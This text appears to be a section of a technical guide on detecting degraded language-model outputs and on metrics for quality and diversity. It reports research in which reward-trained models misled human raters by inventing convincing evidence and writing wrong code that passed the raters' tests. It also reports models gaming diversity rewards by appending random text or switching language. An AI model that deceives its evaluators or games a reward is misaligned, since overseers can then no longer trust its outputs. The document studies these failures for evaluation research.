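Human raters can also miss false statements even when they are looking for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage and generated an argument for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the other, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

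The researchers compared the models before and after reward training. For the questions, the reward came from either a model trained on judgments of similar arguments or a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Raters' overall error rate, before | Raters' overall error rate, after |
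|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, raters' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs' correctness hardly improved. The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds instead of 540).

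Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and it invented more convincing evidence, including economic statistics that persuaded one rater. Its incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. A coherence metric might well have scored the later arguments higher.

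Researchers dispute whether ordinary reward training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems in the question task. The program cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

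Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people.

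In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting long texts is common in training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper did not explain either choice and presented its training as standard practice.

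The critique greatly weakens the claim about the cause but has less effect on the finding about the raters, who accepted most of the wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them. Flawed training can also produce persuasive falsehoods, and a researcher checking the outputs may not know that the training was flawed.

When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, each model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Counting the chosen letters would have exposed this problem, but a reader judging one well-argued answer at a time would not notice it.

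Testing a metric against these raters would be misleading. After the model was trained with the specific reward, the raters misjudged 58.5% of its answers, so a perfect detector of wrong answers would have agreed with them only 41.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

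## Combining the scores and setting thresholds

A check for damaged text has to combine several scores because each detects only some kinds of damage. Three scores that take little compute can detect loops, word salad, copies and paraphrases, provided researchers use the unmodified model's outputs to set the thresholds and then count the outputs that fall outside them. The combination still misses falsehoods, and it can stop working once someone trains a model to pass it.

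### Rare damage disappears in an average

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are loops with a type-token ratio of 0.10, and the rest score 0.80. The loops lower the mean only from 0.80 to 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.793, and they hardly change the median. The mean could fall by as much if healthy outputs ran a few percent longer.

If no healthy output scores below 0.5, the share below 0.5 rises from 0 to 1%, which is much easier to notice. Sorting the outputs from lowest to highest score also puts every loop first. Studies should therefore report the share of outputs beyond a limit and print a few of the worst.

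Diversity scores have the same problem when averaged across prompts. If a model gives the same answer every time on 5 prompts out of 100, and its Vendi Score is 6 on the others, the mean falls only to 5.75.

### Most alarms are false when damage is rare

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are damaged, a detector that catches 95% of damaged outputs and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones will raise 95 true alarms and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of the flagged outputs are healthy. If 20% of the outputs were damaged, the same detector would raise 1,900 true alarms and 160 false ones. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the damage is.

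The share of flagged outputs also overstates the damage, at 2.9% instead of 1%. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct it:

damaged share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01

Healthy text is enough to measure the false alarm rate. The detection rate depends on how the model fails, so the correction is usually approximate.

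Even with many false alarms, the detector saves work. A reviewer would find 95 of the 100 damaged outputs by reading the 293 flagged ones, but would have to read about 9,500 randomly chosen outputs to find as many.

Using several detectors adds false alarms. Four independent checks that each flag 2% of healthy outputs together flag 7.8%, so each would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% to bring the total back to 2%. Flagging only outputs that fail at least two checks would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss damage that only one check detects. For example, a loop fails a repetition check but passes an upper limit on perplexity.

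### Setting the limits on the unmodified model

Because normal scores vary so much, each study needs its own limits. Calibration takes three steps:

1. Have the unmodified model answer the same prompts, at the same temperature and with the same maximum length.
2. For each score, choose a limit that flags a small share of these outputs, such as 1%.
3. Apply the limits to the modified model and compare the shares.

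If a limit is set so that 1% of the unmodified model's outputs exceed it, and 6% of the modified model's outputs do, the extra five percentage points need an explanation. In a sample of 500 unmodified outputs, only five would exceed the limit, so basing it on a few thousand would be safer.

Both sets of outputs must be sampled at the same temperature, because temperature shifts the scores of healthy text too. Holtzman and colleagues measured such a shift in GPT-2's perplexity. If the modified model writes longer answers under the same length limit, researchers should cut both sets to a common length before scoring them and report the change in length separately, since the extra text may be padding.

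This comparison measures change from the unmodified model, whose text may itself be poor. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) describes steering a text generator towards lower perplexity. The researchers included word entropy in the steering signal because minimizing perplexity leads to repetition. They also reported a combined score that divides perplexity and Self-BLEU by the unsteered model's values, so the unsteered model scores 1. At one steering strength, their method had a lower (better) score than the alternatives they plotted. Yet one of its published samples reads "for the times, some parents in staff will be told to do", and the unsteered sample is no more coherent.

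A single combined score can also hide opposite changes in the metrics. If the score multiplies a perplexity ratio by a Self-BLEU ratio, halving the perplexity cancels out a doubling of Self-BLEU, and both could happen as a model converges on one answer.

### Reading quality and diversity together

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can easily improve the quality of its text by giving up variety. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a text generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real text. Many papers had reported that GANs wrote better text than models trained the standard way, to predict the next word, but most had measured only quality.

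One common test uses an artificial language in which researchers can compute the true probability of every text. Quality is the average negative log probability, so lower is better. The best published GAN-style result in the comparison was 6.91. A standard model scored 9.40 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, better than every GAN in the comparison. Near 0 it scored 4.58, but it wrote the same sequence every time.

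Caccia and colleagues sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. One model is better than another if its curve shows higher quality at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the task needs. In their tests, the standard models matched or beat every GAN. The method requires new outputs at each temperature but no human raters.

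The curve of quality against diversity can show whether over-optimization damaged a model or only changed it in a way that a user could reverse. If the model's results at temperature 1 match the original model's at 0.6, training may only have made it more confident. If its quality is lower than the original's at every level of diversity, adjusting the temperature can't undo the damage.

Two methods compared at one setting each may also differ only in their position on the same quality-diversity curve. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, Cho and colleagues, 2020) tested nucleus sampling, top-k sampling (drawing from the k most probable tokens) and temperature at various settings. Crowdworkers gave each text 25 ratings of how likely it was to appear in a news article, and the researchers dropped the five quickest. At equal diversity,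 the three methods produced text of about the same quality.

A curve is unreliable if the scores on its axes are poor measures. Caccia and colleagues tuned a model until its BLEU score against real news matched that of real text, but the three samples they drew made little sense. To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice the value for real text. The choice of scores can also change which model looks better. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), a newer GAN did slightly better than the standard model on an embedding distance, but the standard model appeared more diverse on another pair of scores.

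Human ratings can improve a measure of quality, but they don't measure variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines them with the model's own probabilities in a score called HUSE. A simple classifier guesses whether a person or the model wrote a sentence, based on how typical crowdworkers find the sentence and its log probability per word under the model. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right.

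The model's probabilities reveal missing variety in its outputs. Readers rated the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" as typical as the model's version, but the model would almost never have written the human one. Repeating the calculation with only the ratings gives the quality component, HUSE-Q, and the diversity component is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

| Task and temperature | HUSE | Quality part | Diversity part |
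|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature made individual headlines look almost human to raters, but it made the model's output as a whole easier to distinguish from human writing. HUSE required 20 ratings for each of 200 sentences at each setting, so it is more useful as a standard for testing cheap metrics than as a routine check.

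Le Bronnec and colleagues measure precision and recall for text without raters. Precision is the share of model texts that fall in the human texts' region of embedding space, and recall is the share of human texts that fall in the model texts' region. Each collection's region is made up of balls around its texts, and each ball extends to that text's fourth-nearest neighbour in the same collection.

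A simpler example puts the embeddings on a line, with k = 1. Human texts lie at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and model texts at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Every region has a radius of 1. All the model texts lie within 1 of a human text, so precision is 1, but only the first three human texts lie within 1 of a model text, so recall is 0.5. If a model wrote only the healthy sentence, its regions would shrink to a point and recall would be about zero.

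Precision and recall separate failures that MAUVE can merge. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared news collections with a reference that covered world news and sport. A collection with only world news and one that added business and science had nearly the same MAUVE score, but the first lacked recall and the second lacked precision. Chat-trained models had higher precision and lower recall than the base models they came from. The method uses 4,000 texts from each of the two collections being compared, and the researchers checked it against GPT-3.5 instead of people. It also uses the same GPT-2 embeddings as MAUVE, so it probably shares MAUVE's heavy dependence on how a text ends.

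### A small set of scores

The table shows which scores react to the test texts. A dash means the score needs several outputs. The MAUVE row is for a hypothetical model that writes only text of that kind.

| Score | Loop | Word salad | False sentence | Copied set | Paraphrase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio or seq-rep-4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity, upper limit | No | Yes | No | No | No |
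| Perplexity, upper and lower limits | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Similarity to the prompt | Only if off topic | No | No | No | No |
| Self-BLEU | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| Embedding Vendi Score | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| MAUVE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Three scores together detect every problem except the false sentence: seq-rep-4 for loops, an upper limit on perplexity for word salad, and an embedding Vendi Score for copies and paraphrases. A lower limit on perplexity could replace seq-rep-4, but counting repetitions takes almost no compute and also catches text like Franca and Tong's word list. MAUVE alone detects as many problems, but it needs thousands of texts and a suitable human collection, and it can't identify which outputs are bad.

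The first two scores should also be computed on windows of each output, and the Vendi Score on several answers to each prompt. Self-BLEU helps explain an alarm because it rises with copied text but mostly not with paraphrases.

Wording scores can't replace the embedding score. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for quality alone. The average number of distinct meanings among the answers to each prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. For a 70-billion-parameter model, distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6% even though the average number of distinct meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

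The set still misses invented facts, padding, flattery, sentences in the wrong order and contradictions. Nguyen treats contradiction as a third dimension beside quality and diversity. In one of the thesis's examples, a chatbot tells a customer that the shop is open at the weekend, then says it is closed on Saturday. Detecting these faults requires an LLM judge or a person, with the source document or a known answer to check against.

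The reader should look at a random sample of unflagged outputs as well as the flagged ones. If 1% of the unflagged outputs had a visible fault, a sample of 300 would contain at least one faulty output about 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% have a fault the reader can recognize.

### What happens when a score becomes a training target

Twelve words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 are all different 99.8% of the time. Random words therefore get an almost perfect distinct-n score, and a model trained only to raise that score could learn to produce incoherent text.

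Li and colleagues tested a milder version, multiplying a quality reward by a diversity reward. One diversity reward was the share of an answer's 4-grams that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. The other used a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, where quality meant a correct final answer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts, where a reward model graded the answer.

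| Reward | Mathematics: correct in one attempt | Mathematics: correct at least once in 128 | Chat: different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% | 2.08 |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 22.5% | 54.5% | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meanings | 26.9% | 61.0% | 5.49 |

On mathematics, the model often gamed the 4-gram reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. On chat prompts, the same reward raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge, from 48.7% to 53.8%. The difference may be due to the reward model, which graded the whole answer and so could penalize irrelevant additions.

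*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) supports that explanation. The researchers rewarded a model for diversity and a correct final answer, and it learned to solve the problem and then add random text. When they multiplied the diversity reward by the answer's embedding similarity to the prompt, the model switched to random text on a related subject. The problem did not occur with reward models that graded the whole response.

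*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports another experiment, in which rewarding diversity in all answers made them extremely long and much less accurate. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers avoided both problems. That restriction can't be sufficient in general, since the random text in the previous experiment came after correct answers.

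The diversity formula also matters. The nearest-neighbour reward in *Forty Shades of Blue* prevents one strange answer from raising the score of an otherwise collapsed group.

Once a model has been trained to raise a score, that score is no longer good evidence of variety. Li and colleagues' chat model rewarded for new 4-grams reached a distinct-4 of 95.6%, above the original model's 93.9%, but gave fewer different answers (3.59 against 5.28). The 5.49 for the meaning-based reward needs similar caution, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. A researcher who trains on a score, or uses it to choose a steering strength, needs to check the result with a different score or a reader.
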